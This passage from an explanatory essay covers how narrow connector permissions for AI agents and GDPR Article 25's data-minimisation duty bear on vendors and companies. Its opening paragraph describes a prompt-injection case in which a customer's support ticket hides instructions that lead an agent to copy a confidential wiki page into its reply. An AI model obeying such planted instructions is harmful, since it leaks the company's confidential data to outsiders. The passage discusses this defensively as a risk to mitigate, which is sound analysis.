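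These controls apply to one connector at a time, but some of the danger comes from combining connectors. PromptArmor describes a company that connects an agent to Zendesk, where customers file support tickets, and Confluence, its internal wiki. A customer could file a ticket with hidden instructions, and the agent might copy a confidential wiki page into its reply. Blocking the reply tool would prevent that even if both connectors could still read everything.

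Large customers can also negotiate contracts that require a vendor to state which scope each tool needs, give notice before adding a write tool, offer a read-only version and pay for damage done through tools the customer never enabled. The last term would shift some of the risk back to the vendor, and Anderson and Moore's account suggests that this would change the vendor's choices more than advice would. An individual on a free plan can't negotiate these terms, but benefits if the vendor ships the same narrow version to everybody.

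In the European Union, Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says that an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must ensure that, by default, it processes "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose". The duty covers how much data the organisation collects, how far it processes the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them. A breach can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

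A company that connects an agent to its customer records is normally the controller for those records. If it wants the agent to summarise support tickets, it would struggle to justify a default that also gives the agent access to staff files and medical notes. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on Article 25, a controller that uses bought-in software should switch off functions that don't fit its purpose. A company that accepts every tool in a connector because the vendor enabled them would therefore find it hard to blame the vendor for the excess access.

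Article 25 has less force against vendors because it binds controllers, while the GDPR only encourages software makers to design with data protection in mind. A vendor may be a controller for data it uses for its own purposes, and Anthropic tells vendors to handle their GDPR obligations independently of Claude. But much of the pressure on vendors would have to come from customers who refuse to buy a connector they can't lawfully leave on its default settings.

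The article also covers only personal data, so it doesn't limit an agent's ability to delete a code repository that contains none. And a company could define its purpose as "helping staff with whatever they ask", which would make almost any access look necessary. Regulators generally expect a more specific purpose, but it's harder to say how specific it should be for a general-purpose agent.

American law offers less help. The Federal Trade Commission's case against the maker of the Android flashlight app rested on deception. A vendor might run a similar risk if it advertises a connector for reading files but also requests permission to delete them. If the vendor discloses forty unneeded tools on its consent screen, it has not deceived users, and the same argument would not apply.
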